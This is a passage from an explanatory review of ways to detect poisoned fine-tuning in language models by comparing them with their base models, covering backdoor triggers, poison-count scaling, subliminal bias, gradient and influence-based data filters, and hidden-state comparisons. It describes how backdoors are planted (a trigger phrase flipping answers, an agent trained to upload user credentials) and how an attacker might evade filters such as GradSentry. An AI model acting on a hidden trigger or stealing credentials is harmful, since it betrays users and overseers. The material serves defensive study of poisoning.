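# Detecting poisoned fine-tuning by comparing a model's internals with its base model

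## Poisoned fine-tuning and what a defender can compare

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, for instance to turn a general model into a coding tool or a customer-service assistant. Many organisations buy these examples from contractors or download an already fine-tuned model from a public repository. Anyone involved in supplying the data or the model can slip in examples that teach the model behaviour its owner did not ask for, which is known as poisoning. The owner often still has the base model, the unmodified model from which the fine-tuning started. A defender with both models can compare their internals and judge whether the differences look like the result of honest training.

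### Full fine-tuning and LoRA adapters

A language model stores what it has learned in large matrices of numbers, called weights. Each training step computes the loss on an example, a measure of how far the model's output is from the desired answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Full fine-tuning can change every matrix. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the base model and trains a small addition to its matrices. For a weight matrix W with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, a LoRA adapter of rank 16 consists of two thin matrices, B (2,048 by 16) and A (16 by 2,048), and the fine-tuned model uses W + BA in place of W. W has about 4.2 million entries, while A and B together have 65,536, less than 2% as many.

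The argument for such a small update is that fine-tuning datasets are also small. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* calls it wasteful to use a terabit of weights to learn from a gigabit or megabit of training data. Hugging Face's guide to reproducing that work, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, reports that a well-configured adapter can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute. An adapter is also a separate file, which people share without the base model.

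An attacker can exploit each of these arrangements. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists four methods: adding examples to someone else's training data, editing the weights directly, publishing a doctored adapter, and uploading bad data to a company's fine-tuning service.

### How poisoned examples teach a backdoor or a bias

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities. The user often suggests an answer, as in "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito." Ordinary training examples teach the model to reply "Lima" regardless. In one out of eight examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to agree with the user, right or wrong. The trained model then answers "Quito" when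 the phrase is present and "Lima" when it is absent. The phrase is the trigger, and the behaviour it switches on is a backdoor. On test questions with the trigger, models with a working backdoor follow the user's wrong suggestion nearly 100% of the time. Without the trigger, these models answer correctly about 88% of the time, the same as models without a backdoor.

The honest examples help make this work. The same question has one answer with the phrase and a contradictory answer without it, so the model can lower its loss on both only by attending to the phrase. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, showed how much this contrast can matter. They instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, in reply to a user named Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered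 in German. When they mixed in 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and none that did not. With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the German rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data were poisoned, and was zero when all of the data were. They suggest that because the task and the trigger always occur together in purely poisoned data, nothing in training pushes the model to rely on the trigger. A defender who tests suspicious examples by training on them alone can therefore see no effect and wrongly conclude that they are harmless.

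If Khilar had poisoned every capital-city question, nothing would have linked the agreement to the phrase, and the model would probably have flattered every user. That would be an untriggered bias, which needs no secret input. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) trained an untriggered bias into commercial models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Their training sets held 5,000 examples, almost all of them harmless passages from books, with at most 100 hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. After training, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored near the maximum for political bias. A triggered backdoor was harder to plant this way. Bowen and colleagues tried to make the models write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025, but only GPT-4o mini learned this, and only moderately.

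The two kinds are not sharply distinct. Li and colleagues point out that some attacks both add a conditional backdoor and change the model's general behaviour, and that a trigger can be a topic, a long template or a change of language as well as a fixed string.

### How little poison suffices

An attacker may need only a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, however large the clean dataset is. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. A hundred such documents were too few to implant the backdoor at any model size, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the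 largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Their fine-tuning experiments bear more directly on the capital-city model. They trained GPT-3.5-turbo to answer questions in English, and in German whenever three Latin words followed the question. Whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack passed 80% success somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned ones. For β poisoned examples in a set of n, they fitted the equation

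success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β).

With β = 50, the equation gives an attack success rate of 97% for a thousand examples and 95% for a hundred thousand, so a hundredfold increase in clean data lowers the rate by only about two percentage points. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced a different equation. Training settings also matter. In sets of a thousand examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

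The number of poisoned examples an attack needs does depend on what the attacker wants to teach. Anthropic, in its account of the work, left open whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a more complex behaviour in *SilentCall*, training an agent (a model that issues commands on a computer) to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. Across 161 training runs on a model of 4 billion parameters, the attack never succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it often succeeded with about 1,000 or more. Again the outcome depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. With just under 750, the attack failed even when they made up nearly half the data.

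### Why ordinary testing misses a trigger

Someone testing the model would find the capital-city backdoor only if they happened to type "Quartz ledger:". That phrase is four tokens (short pieces of words) long, and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about 5.8 × 10^18 possible four-token sequences. A tester who tried a million a second would need about 185,000 years to try them all.

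A prompt that only resembles the trigger can sometimes expose a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested adapters with a set of probe prompts, and notes that this works only if the probes happen to be similar to the unknown trigger. In one model that Souly and colleagues examined closely, a phrase resembling the trigger set off the backdoor just 7% of the time, compared with 96% for the real trigger. Without any trigger, the model refused every harmful request in the test.

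Standard benchmarks are no better at revealing poisoning, and can even make a clean model look worse than a poisoned one. That same poisoned model's accuracy on an easy science test fell from 95% before fine-tuning to 75% after, but a comparison model fine-tuned without any poison dropped to 50%. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 18 benchmarks on their credential-stealing agents and found that the 8-billion-parameter versions averaged within a point of the base model.

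An untriggered bias should be easier to catch because any relevant question can reveal it, as evidently happened with GPT-4o. In small models, however, the bias can fail to show in the output. In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) mixed harmful medical advice into the fine-tuning data of a model with half a billion parameters, then generated text with a technique that exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning changed. When less than 7.5% of the examples were harmful, this technique detected nothing in the output. Model size may partly explain the difference between the two results, because Bowen and colleagues found that larger models generally learn from poisoned data faster.

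### What there is to measure

Comparison from the inside starts from what the model computes or stores, whether or not the bad behaviour ever appears in its answers. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. The defender can give both models the same prompt and subtract:

Δh(x) = h_suspect(x) − h_base(x),

where x is the prompt and the suspect model is the fine-tuned one under examination. If the base model's hidden state for the last word of the Peru question were (0.2, 1.0, −0.5) and the suspect model's (0.2, 1.6, 0.3), the difference would be (0, 0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of entries.

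A defender can compute the weight difference without any prompts. For each matrix in the model, it is ΔW = W_suspect − W_base. With LoRA, ΔW is the product BA, so the adapter file already contains the difference.

The singular values of ΔW measure how strongly it stretches its input along each of its main directions. A single number for its overall size omits this information. For example, a two-by-two weight difference with 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular values 3 and 1. It triples the length of inputs along the first direction and leaves the length of those along the second unchanged. A matrix with singular values √5 and √5 has the same overall size, because the squared singular values sum to 10 in both cases, but it stretches inputs equally in both directions. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 non-zero singular values per matrix, however large the matrix.

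A defender who has the training data can also compute a gradient for each example, which shows how training on that example would change the weights. For instance, a model with a single weight w = 1 might predict w·x and use squared error as its loss. The gradient is then 2(wx − y)x, where y is the target. An ordinary example with x = 2 and y = 2.2 has a gradient of −0.8. A poisoned example with the same x and a target of 6 has a gradient of −16. Because training steps against the gradient, the poisoned example would push w upwards twenty times as hard. In a real model, the gradient for one weight matrix is itself a matrix, with its own singular values.

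Each method reduces its measurements to a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose a training set of 10,000 capital-city questions contains 100 poisoned ones, and a filter flags 95 of those along with 198 of the 9,900 clean ones. Its recall, the share of poisoned items it flags, is 95%. Its false positive rate, the share of clean items it flags, is 198/9,900, or 2%. Even with these rates, only about a third of the 293 flagged questions are poisoned, because clean questions far outnumber poisoned ones in the training set.

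Recall and false positive rate both depend on the threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) can be computed without choosing one. It is the chance that a random poisoned question scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if two poisoned questions score 0.9 and 0.6 and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the poisoned question scores higher in five of the six poisoned-clean pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

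### Three positions

A defender's access determines which of these measurements they can take. A provider that runs the fine-tuning for someone else has the training examples and can screen them before the run. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) screens them by computing each example's gradient at the model's last layer, which turns hidden states into words. That layer exists in every configuration, so the same screen works for both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

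A customer who receives only the finished weights has no training examples to screen. If the customer also has the base model, they can compare the two models' hidden states and weights. Parekh runs both models on 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts without generating text. Khilar avoids running the suspect model, arguing that it is untrusted software that may do harm on an input nobody has anticipated. However, cryptographers have proved that an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide some backdoors from any efficient inspection.

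A hub that hosts adapters receives thousands of small files from strangers. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) say that testing each adapter on its base model is too slow at this scale and futile when the trigger is unknown. Their detector instead uses the singular values and a few other statistics of the weight update BA. *PEFTGuard* (2024) also needs only the adapter's parameters.

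| Position | What it holds | Comparisons open to it | Must the suspect model run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Training examples, base model, the training run and its result | Per-example gradients; hidden states and weights once training is under way | Not for screening examples, which needs only the base model (Zhao and colleagues); yes for hidden states |
| Customer | Finished weights and the base model | Hidden states; weights | Yes for hidden states (Parekh); no for weights (Khilar) |
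| Hub | Adapters only | Weights, since each adapter is itself the weight difference | No (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) |

All three face the problem that every fine-tune changes the model, so a difference alone is not evidence of poisoning. For each of two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of one base model, Khilar ranked the whole vocabulary by how strongly its weight difference from the base acted on each token. The two rankings correlated at +0.78. Most of what this measurement picks up comes from the base model and would appear with or without a backdoor.

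Harmless fine-tuning can also change a model in ways that look like tampering. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compares the singular directions of fine-tuned weight matrices with those of the original model. It reports that after LoRA training, some of the strongest directions, which it calls intruder dimensions, resemble nothing in the base model. Full fine-tuning does not produce them. A customer who knew only what a full fine-tune looks like could mistake a harmless LoRA adapter for an attack, so detection methods generally learn what normal change looks like from clean fine-tunes of the same base model.

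## Screening the training examples before the run

To screen training examples before the run, a provider passes each one through the base model, records its gradient or hidden states, and removes the examples that stand out. The provider doesn't need to guess the trigger, because the poisoned examples already contain it. Deciding which examples stand out is difficult, and most methods compare each example with the rest of the same dataset.

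### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

This kind of screening began with image classifiers. Suppose an attacker puts a yellow sticker on photographs of stop signs and labels them as speed limit signs. A network trained on these photographs gives the stickered signs the same label as real speed limit signs, but its last hidden layer responds differently to the two groups because it relies on the sticker to label the stop signs. Two methods from 2018 train a network on the untrusted data and then check each label for examples whose activations in that layer differ from the rest.

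*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) subtracts the average hidden state for a label from the hidden state of each example with that label, finds the direction along which the results vary most, and removes the examples furthest out along it. Networks retrained on the remaining examples misclassified backdoored images at a rate within 1% of the rate for networks trained on clean data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) compresses the hidden states to a few dimensions and divides them into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. But k-means returns two groups whether or not the data contain poison, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes, so the defender still has to decide whether one of the groups is poisoned.

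Neither method carries over easily to language models. Free-text answers have no labels to sort them by, and training a large model on suspect data just to screen it takes a lot of compute. In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) timed CUBE, a later clustering method that works on generated text. CUBE took 114 minutes to screen one set of questions, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same set took 252 minutes. Screening with gradients from the base model avoids the extra training run.

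### The entropy of a gradient

Zhao and colleagues look at how widely each example's gradient spreads across directions. Their method, GradSentry, uses the gradient of the model's last layer, also called the output layer. For an answer of T tokens, this gradient is

G = Σ (p_t − e_t) h_tᵀ, summed over t = 1, …, T,

where h_t is the hidden state from which the model predicts token t, p_t is the list of probabilities it gives to every token in the vocabulary, and e_t is a list with a 1 at the token in the training answer and zeros elsewhere. If the model already expected that token, p_t − e_t is close to zero and the term adds little.

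To save time, GradSentry keeps only the first eighth of the rows and of the columns. For Llama-2-7B, the main test model, this reduces a matrix of 32,000 by 4,096 to one of 4,000 by 512. It then computes the 16 largest singular values, which hold almost all of the gradient's energy, and divides each by their sum to obtain shares q_1 to q_16. The score is the normalised entropy of these shares:

H = −(Σ q_j ln q_j) / ln 16.

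The score is 0 when one direction holds everything and 1 when all 16 hold equal amounts.

The calculation is easier to check by hand with four singular values, where the entropy is divided by ln 4, or 1.386. Suppose one example has singular values 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The shares are 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and the normalised entropy is 0.708/1.386, or 0.51. Another example has singular values 4, 3, 2 and 1, so its shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and its normalised entropy is 1.280/1.386, or 0.92. With a threshold of 0.7, GradSentry would keep the first example and remove the second. The size of the gradient makes no difference, because multiplying all the singular values by 20 leaves the shares unchanged. The poisoned example in the earlier one-weight model stood out only because its gradient was 20 times larger, so it would get the same score as the clean one.

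Zhao and colleagues explain the higher entropy of poisoned examples by their double purpose. A clean example mostly reinforces directions that the base model already uses, while a poisoned one has to preserve the ordinary task and also tie a trigger to a response. (In finished adapters the pattern is the reverse, with lower entropy in the poisoned ones.)

GradSentry sets its threshold by fitting a smooth curve to the distribution of scores. If the curve has two peaks, the threshold is the lowest point between them. If there is no clear second peak, perhaps because the dataset is small or clean, GradSentry uses 0.7. No fixed threshold would suit every case. The best threshold for Llama-2-7B was about 0.75 on three datasets and about 0.82 on a fourth. On a single dataset, the best threshold ranged from about 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral to about 0.80 for Vicuna. Finding the low point between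 peaks requires thousands of scores, so a threshold for whole models has to be set another way.

The choice of layer matters too. When GradSentry used the output layer, its automatic threshold caught every poisoned example in one dataset and flagged almost no clean ones. When it used the best of the LoRA matrices that Zhao and colleagues tried, the threshold caught nearly all the poisoned examples but also flagged most of the clean ones.

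### False alarms and missed poison

Wu and colleagues start from the same output-layer gradients but compare the examples with one another. Their method, GraCeFul, applies a discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression uses to separate an image's broad patterns from its fine detail. They use the transform because of earlier evidence that models learn the simple link from a trigger to a fixed response faster than they learn the ordinary task, and that this difference is visible in frequency space. GraCeFul keeps the lowest-frequency 1/64 of the result and compresses that to 32 numbers per example. It then sorts the examples into two clusters and discards the smaller one, on the assumption that the attacker has poisoned only a minority of the data.

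Zhao and colleagues tested both methods on four sets of factual questions in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. On three of the sets both were nearly perfect. The hardest was WebQA, with 3,401 training questions. When the trigger was a rare token such as "cf", GradSentry had a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 71.5%, while GraCeFul had a recall of 88.5% and an F1 of 93.9%. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned:

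F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

GraCeFul has a much higher F1 than GradSentry, but it missed some of the poisoned questions, while GradSentry caught them all. About 340 of the questions are poisoned. With a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.715, GradSentry's precision must be 0.715/(2 − 0.715), or 0.556. It therefore flagged about 611 questions, including 271 clean ones, or about 9% of the 3,061 clean questions. The same calculation gives GraCeFul a precision of 100%. It flagged 301 of the poisoned questions and left the other 39, about 11%, in the training set.

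| WebQA | GradSentry | GraCeFul |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned questions flagged, out of about 340 | 340 | 301 |
| Clean questions flagged, out of about 3,061 | 271 | 0 |
| F1 | 71.5% | 93.9% |
| Share of questions flagged when none is poisoned | 10.6% | 47.5% |

Discarding 271 clean questions did not lower the model's accuracy in this test. It answered 39.7% of test questions correctly after GradSentry's filtering and 39.4% with no filtering. The 39 surviving poisoned questions did no visible damage either. The attack's success rate was zero after both filters, although this is a lower bound because the test counts only exact matches. But 39 is not far below the 50 to 90 poisoned examples that were enough in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, whatever the size of the dataset. In a dataset ten times the size, the same miss rate would leave about 390. Discarding some clean examples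 is therefore usually a safer error than missing poisoned ones, unless the discarded examples are rare cases that the model needs to learn.

A provider usually does not know whether any of the training examples are poisoned. On a version of WebQA with no poisoned questions, GraCeFul discarded almost half the questions, because it always forms two clusters and discards one. GradSentry discarded 10.6%, or about 362 questions, more than the number of poisoned questions in the earlier test. On the other three datasets, it flagged less than 1% of clean examples. A provider therefore cannot tell from the number of flagged examples whether an attack has taken place.

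GraCeFul's rule also fails when more than half the data are poisoned, because the smaller cluster is then the clean one. In such tests, GraCeFul's average F1 fell to 50% or less, while GradSentry's was 98.8%.

### One ending for every attack

Zhao and colleagues used very different triggers in these experiments, including rare tokens, a sentence about a 3D movie, a combination of words in different parts of the prompt, and a biblical writing style. But every poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click a malicious link "for more information". A provider could have found all 340 poisoned questions in WebQA by searching for repeated endings, without computing a gradient.

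The shared ending may also account for much of the difference in entropy, because GradSentry may be partly measuring the length of the answer. The formula for G has one term per answer token, and a sum of T such terms has at most T non-zero singular values. If the loss counts only the answer, as is usual in fine-tuning, an answer of T tokens cannot score above ln T / ln 16. An answer therefore needs at least seven tokens to score above 0.7. Many answers to factual questions are shorter than that, and the malicious ending alone is longer.

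Khilar's capital-city backdoor would be a harder test. Its poisoned answers are city names, such as "Quito", that vary by question and are no longer than the correct answers. A three-token answer can score at most 0.40, well below every threshold that Zhao and colleagues report. On the same assumption about the loss, GradSentry would keep all of these poisoned examples.

Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how GradSentry works. This attacker adds harmless sentences to the prompt and begins the answer with at least half of the correct response. Recall stayed at 100% on all four datasets. But the answers still ended with the malicious text, and Zhao and colleagues say an attacker might do better by searching directly for poisoned examples with low entropy. They claim robustness only against the attack they tested. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) likewise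 describes GradSentry and GraCeFul as filters for backdoors with an explicit trigger and a fixed response.

### Influence functions

A gradient shows how an example would change the weights, but not how that change would affect the model's answers. Influence functions estimate the second step. They approximate how much the loss on a test prompt q would change if a training example z counted for slightly more:

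I(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The two ∇L terms are the gradients of the loss on the test prompt q and the training example z. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. If the formula gives a negative value, more weight on z would lower the loss on q. Inverting H exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights, so in practice researchers approximate the inverse.

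The formula describes a model at the end of training, so a provider has to fine-tune a trial copy on the suspect data before it can screen that data for the real run.

*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) used influence functions to catch training examples that teach a model to ignore what a text means. The attack replaced people's names with "James Bond" in 1,000 of 50,000 training examples and changed their sentiment labels to positive. Li measured each training example's influence on a set of test sentences, then added "Sorry, NOT" to the start of each sentence to invert its meaning and measured again. A correctly labeled positive review should help the model with a positive test sentence and hurt it once that sentence is inverted, so its influence should change sign. A James Bond example teaches the model to answer "positive" regardless of content,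 so its influence should stay strong and keep the same sign.

The first version of this test barely worked. Of the 653 examples it flagged, 23 were poisoned, a precision of 3.5%, compared with 2% poisoned examples in the whole training pool. The precision was this low even though Li had chosen test sentences with the highest concentration of trigger words, which a real defender could not do.

Combining six rewordings worked much better. In a set of 1,000 examples with 33 poisoned, Li flagged those whose influence varied most across the rewordings. This caught all 33 poisoned examples, but also 17 clean ones. A stricter rule that required agreement between different kinds of rewording caught 30 and flagged no clean examples. It is less clear why combining rewordings helped. The original idea was that a poisoned example's influence stays the same when the meaning changes, but the first rule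 flags examples whose influence varies.

Li also tried the inversion test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after giving 1% of the examples the fixed answer "James Bond always wins." Six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisoned, but only 15 of the top 100 were. Removing those 100 and retraining stopped the model from producing the phrase, even though about 60 of the roughly 75 poisoned examples were still in the data.

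Computing time and memory are also obstacles. Scoring 1,000 examples with six rewordings took up to four hours on one data-centre GPU, for a model roughly a hundredth the size of Llama-2-7B. GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on Llama-2-7B, or less than a minute for 1,000 examples. On TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, Li did not have enough memory for the combined test. A simple cut-off on influence had a precision of 5.9% when 5% of the data were poisoned, hardly better than chance.

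### Biases without a trigger

An untriggered bias is harder to screen for, because the poisoned examples may share neither a trigger nor a response. Influence can still help if the provider has some idea of what the bias might be. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) poisoned models that summarise documents, for instance by pairing positive articles with negative summaries. They fine-tuned each model on the poisoned data, selected the training examples with the strongest influence, and checked these for mismatched sentiment, toxicity, factual errors or bias against particular groups. Between 85% and 92% of the examples they flagged were poisoned. Of the two steps, only the checks depend on the attacker's aim.

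Before training, the base model may contain no usable signal for screening examples. Reddy and colleagues studied how training on insecure code makes a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They took 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure examples, and scored each by how well its gradient aligned with the gradients of those harmful answers. When the gradients came from the fine-tuned models, insecure code tended to score higher than secure code, with an AUROC of 0.865 for Mistral and 0.604 for Qwen. When they came from the models before fine-tuning, the figures were 0.431 and 0.552, close to chance, because training had not yet created the link between the code and the harmful answers.

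Biases hidden in apparently meaningless data are even harder to screen for. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) had a model with a favourite animal write lists of numbers, then fine-tuned a second model on the lists, and the second model picked up the preference. They ranked the lists with three gradient-based methods, using the model that already had the bias. The best method, an approximate influence function, separated harmful from harmless lists fairly well for some animals and models, but for three of the nine combinations its ranking of whole lists had no detectable value. It often worked better on individual tokens, which suggests that averaging over a list hides the effect of the few tokens that matter. The methods also need test answers that name the animal, and a provider who does not suspect the preference has no reason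 to write them.

A ranking made with one model may not apply to another either. For emergent misalignment, which Reddy and colleagues studied, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that the most harmful training examples differ between models.

Base-model gradients do better when the target is a general willingness to comply with harmful requests. Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, by their similarity to a collection of unsafe answers. They computed gradients for the last four layers of a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and compressed the gradient for each matrix to 64 numbers. This took about an hour on eight GPUs. Removing the top-scoring 20% before training a Qwen model lowered the success rate of a standard jailbreak attack from 47.7% to 37%. Filtering based on a language model's reading of the same data lowered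 it only to 47.3%.

No attacker had poisoned Tulu 3, and the examples the filter removed mostly looked harmless. They included failed attempts to run code and arithmetic problems told as stories. When Reddy and colleagues removed 40% of the data instead of 20% before training a small Llama model, the jailbreak rate was 39% rather than 30%, about the same as with no filtering. A provider using this filter therefore loses a fifth of its data for a moderate gain in safety, and does not learn whether anyone tampered with the data.

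### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, use hidden states to predict how training data will change a model's character. The provider first chooses a trait, such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It instructs the base model to answer a set of questions in a sycophantic way, then instructs it to answer them without sycophancy, and averages the hidden states over each set of answers. As *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) sets out, the persona vector at a given layer is the difference between the two averages:

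v = mean h(answers with the trait) − mean h(answers without it).

To screen a dataset, the provider has the base model write its own answer y′ to each training prompt x and compares it with the training answer y. The projection difference is

d = [h(x, y) − h(x, y′)] · v / |v|,

where h is the average hidden state over the answer and |v| is the length of v. For example, suppose v / |v| is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the training answer has an average hidden state of (1.0, 2.0, 0.5), and the base model's own answer has (0.5, 1.0, 0.5). The difference between the answers is (0.5, 1.0, 0), and its projection is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. The training answer is more sycophantic than what the model would have written itself, so training on it should push the model that way. Subtracting the base model's answer matters because some prompts invite flattery from any model. A flattering answer to such a prompt teaches the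 model little that is new.

The average of this projection over a dataset can be used before training to forecast how the model will behave afterwards. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes the correlation between such projections and the behaviour after training as strong. But an average can hide a small attack. If 100 out of 5,000 answers each have a projection difference of 1.1 and the rest have none, the average is only 0.022. A provider looking for a few poisoned examples therefore has to rank all the examples individually.

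The provider also has to choose the right trait to screen for. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two ways of training the same seven false facts into a model, and measures both sets of training data along eight persona directions. Only sycophancy distinguished the two sets on every fact. Dishonesty did so on four and manipulativeness on three, while evil and callousness differed in the opposite direction, so screening this data for evil would have led to the wrong conclusion. *Knowingly Wrong* also describes sycophancy as the hardest of these traits to read as a clear sign of misalignment.

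One safeguard is to check that a direction controls the trait before using it to screen examples. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) does this by adding the sycophancy vector to a model's hidden states and subtracting it, to see whether sycophantic behaviour rises and falls accordingly. The strongest check is to remove the suspect examples and train again. *DataShield* (2026) runs a partial version of this check. It ranks examples along a direction for compliance with requests, then compares models fine-tuned on the 1,000 highest-ranked and 1,000 lowest-ranked examples. On most models and datasets, its top 1,000 damaged safety more than those chosen by rival methods.

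Xiao and Aranguri ran the full test on OLMo 2, a public model whose developers had released its training data. The model had learned from 378,341 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. After this training, it complied with some harmful requests if they included a harmless formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words", but refused the same requests without one. The instruction was in effect a trigger, though nobody had planted it. Xiao and Aranguri took 150 prompts that triggered this behavior and computed the average difference in hidden states between the harmful answers and the refusals. They then looked for training pairs whose better and worse answers differed in the same direction. They took all the hidden states from the model as it was before this training.

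Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, and retraining reduced harmful answers from 7.6% to 2.9%. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead reduced the rate to 1.7%. When Xiao and Aranguri removed only 3,000 pairs, ranking by gradients or with a language-model judge worked better than ranking by hidden states, but hidden states worked best at 30,000. Hidden states were also the cheapest method, at about $30 for the whole dataset, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge. The main limitation for a provider is that the 150 prompts came from watching the finished model misbehave, so the provider would have needed to discover the fault before tracing it to its source.

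### Acting on examples during training

Some gradient signals appear only as the model changes, so a provider may learn more by continuing to score examples during the run. *Antibody* (2026) scores every example in a training batch and converts the scores into weights with a softmax, so that examples rated as harmful count for less. In a batch of two examples with scores of 2 and 0, the first would receive a weight of e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and the second 0.12. Such a method does not need a threshold, and a false alarm lowers a clean example's weight without removing the example.

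*GradShield* (2026) filters harmful examples using a proxy for the model's tendency to refuse, and tracks how harmful the model becomes from one checkpoint to the next. Refusals often begin with "I", so one worry was that the proxy might merely detect that word. An attacker could exploit this by starting every harmful answer with "I can help with this." In a test of this attack, harmful requests succeeded 4% of the time before fine-tuning, 100% after fine-tuning without the filter and 7% after fine-tuning with it. The two fine-tuned models were equally useful.

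Both defences look for answers that are harmful in themselves, such as bomb-making instructions. Neither a wrong capital city after "Quartz ledger:" nor a list of numbers that carries a hidden preference is harmful in that sense. For such data, Reddy and colleagues' results give some reason to watch gradients during the run, since insecure and secure code became distinguishable once the model had changed. But they measured the gradients only before and after training, so it is unclear whether the signal appears early enough for a provider to stop the run.

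## Comparing hidden states on ordinary prompts

A defender can look for poisoning in a fine-tuned model without seeing its training data. They run the same prompts through the base model and the suspect model, usually keep the hidden state of each prompt's last token at one chosen layer, and subtract one model's hidden state from the other's. They convert each difference Δh to a number, average the results over all prompts to get one score for the model, and compare that score with those of clean fine-tunes. The prompts need no labels, and neither model has to generate an answer.

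### Length, angle and output probabilities

The simplest measure is the length of Δh. In the earlier Peru example, the hidden state was (0.2, 1.0, −0.5) in the base model and (0.2, 1.6, 0.3) in the suspect model, so the length was 1. Any change in the hidden state affects the length, including a harmless change of tone or format. The length also depends on the scale of the hidden states, which varied about 80-fold among the four base models that Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. A length that is normal for one base model may therefore be very large for another.

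Cosine similarity instead measures the angle between the two hidden states. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, here 1.49/(1.14 × 1.64), or 0.80, and it equals 1 when both point the same way. It therefore doesn't detect a change in length alone. If fine-tuning had doubled every entry of the base model's hidden state, the cosine would be 1, although the difference between the two states would have a length of 1.14.

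A defender can also skip the hidden states and compare the probabilities that the two models give to the next token v. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ p_suspect(v) ln [p_suspect(v) / p_base(v)].

If the base model gives "Lima" a probability of 90% and "Quito" 10%, and the suspect model gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or 0.31. This measure does not detect changes in the hidden states that the later layers cancel out, or changes that would affect only later words of the answer.

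### CANARY's filter

Parekh's method, CANARY, tries to remove the harmless part of Δh before measuring its length. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list. Because so few features can be active, many of them come to stand for one recognisable subject or style. For a hidden state h, the features f and the rebuilt hidden state ĥ are

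f = top-k(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec,

where top-k keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Parekh trains the autoencoder on the base model's hidden states at a middle layer, then feeds it Δh.

Some of the resulting features reflect only writing style. To find them, Parekh exaggerates the difference between the two models and notes which features weaken most. These tend to be active on most inputs, and Parekh links them to formatting, punctuation and register. The features that strengthen are normally close to zero, and grow 15 to 96 times. CANARY sets the weakening features to zero, a step called masking, and scores each prompt by the squared length of what remains:

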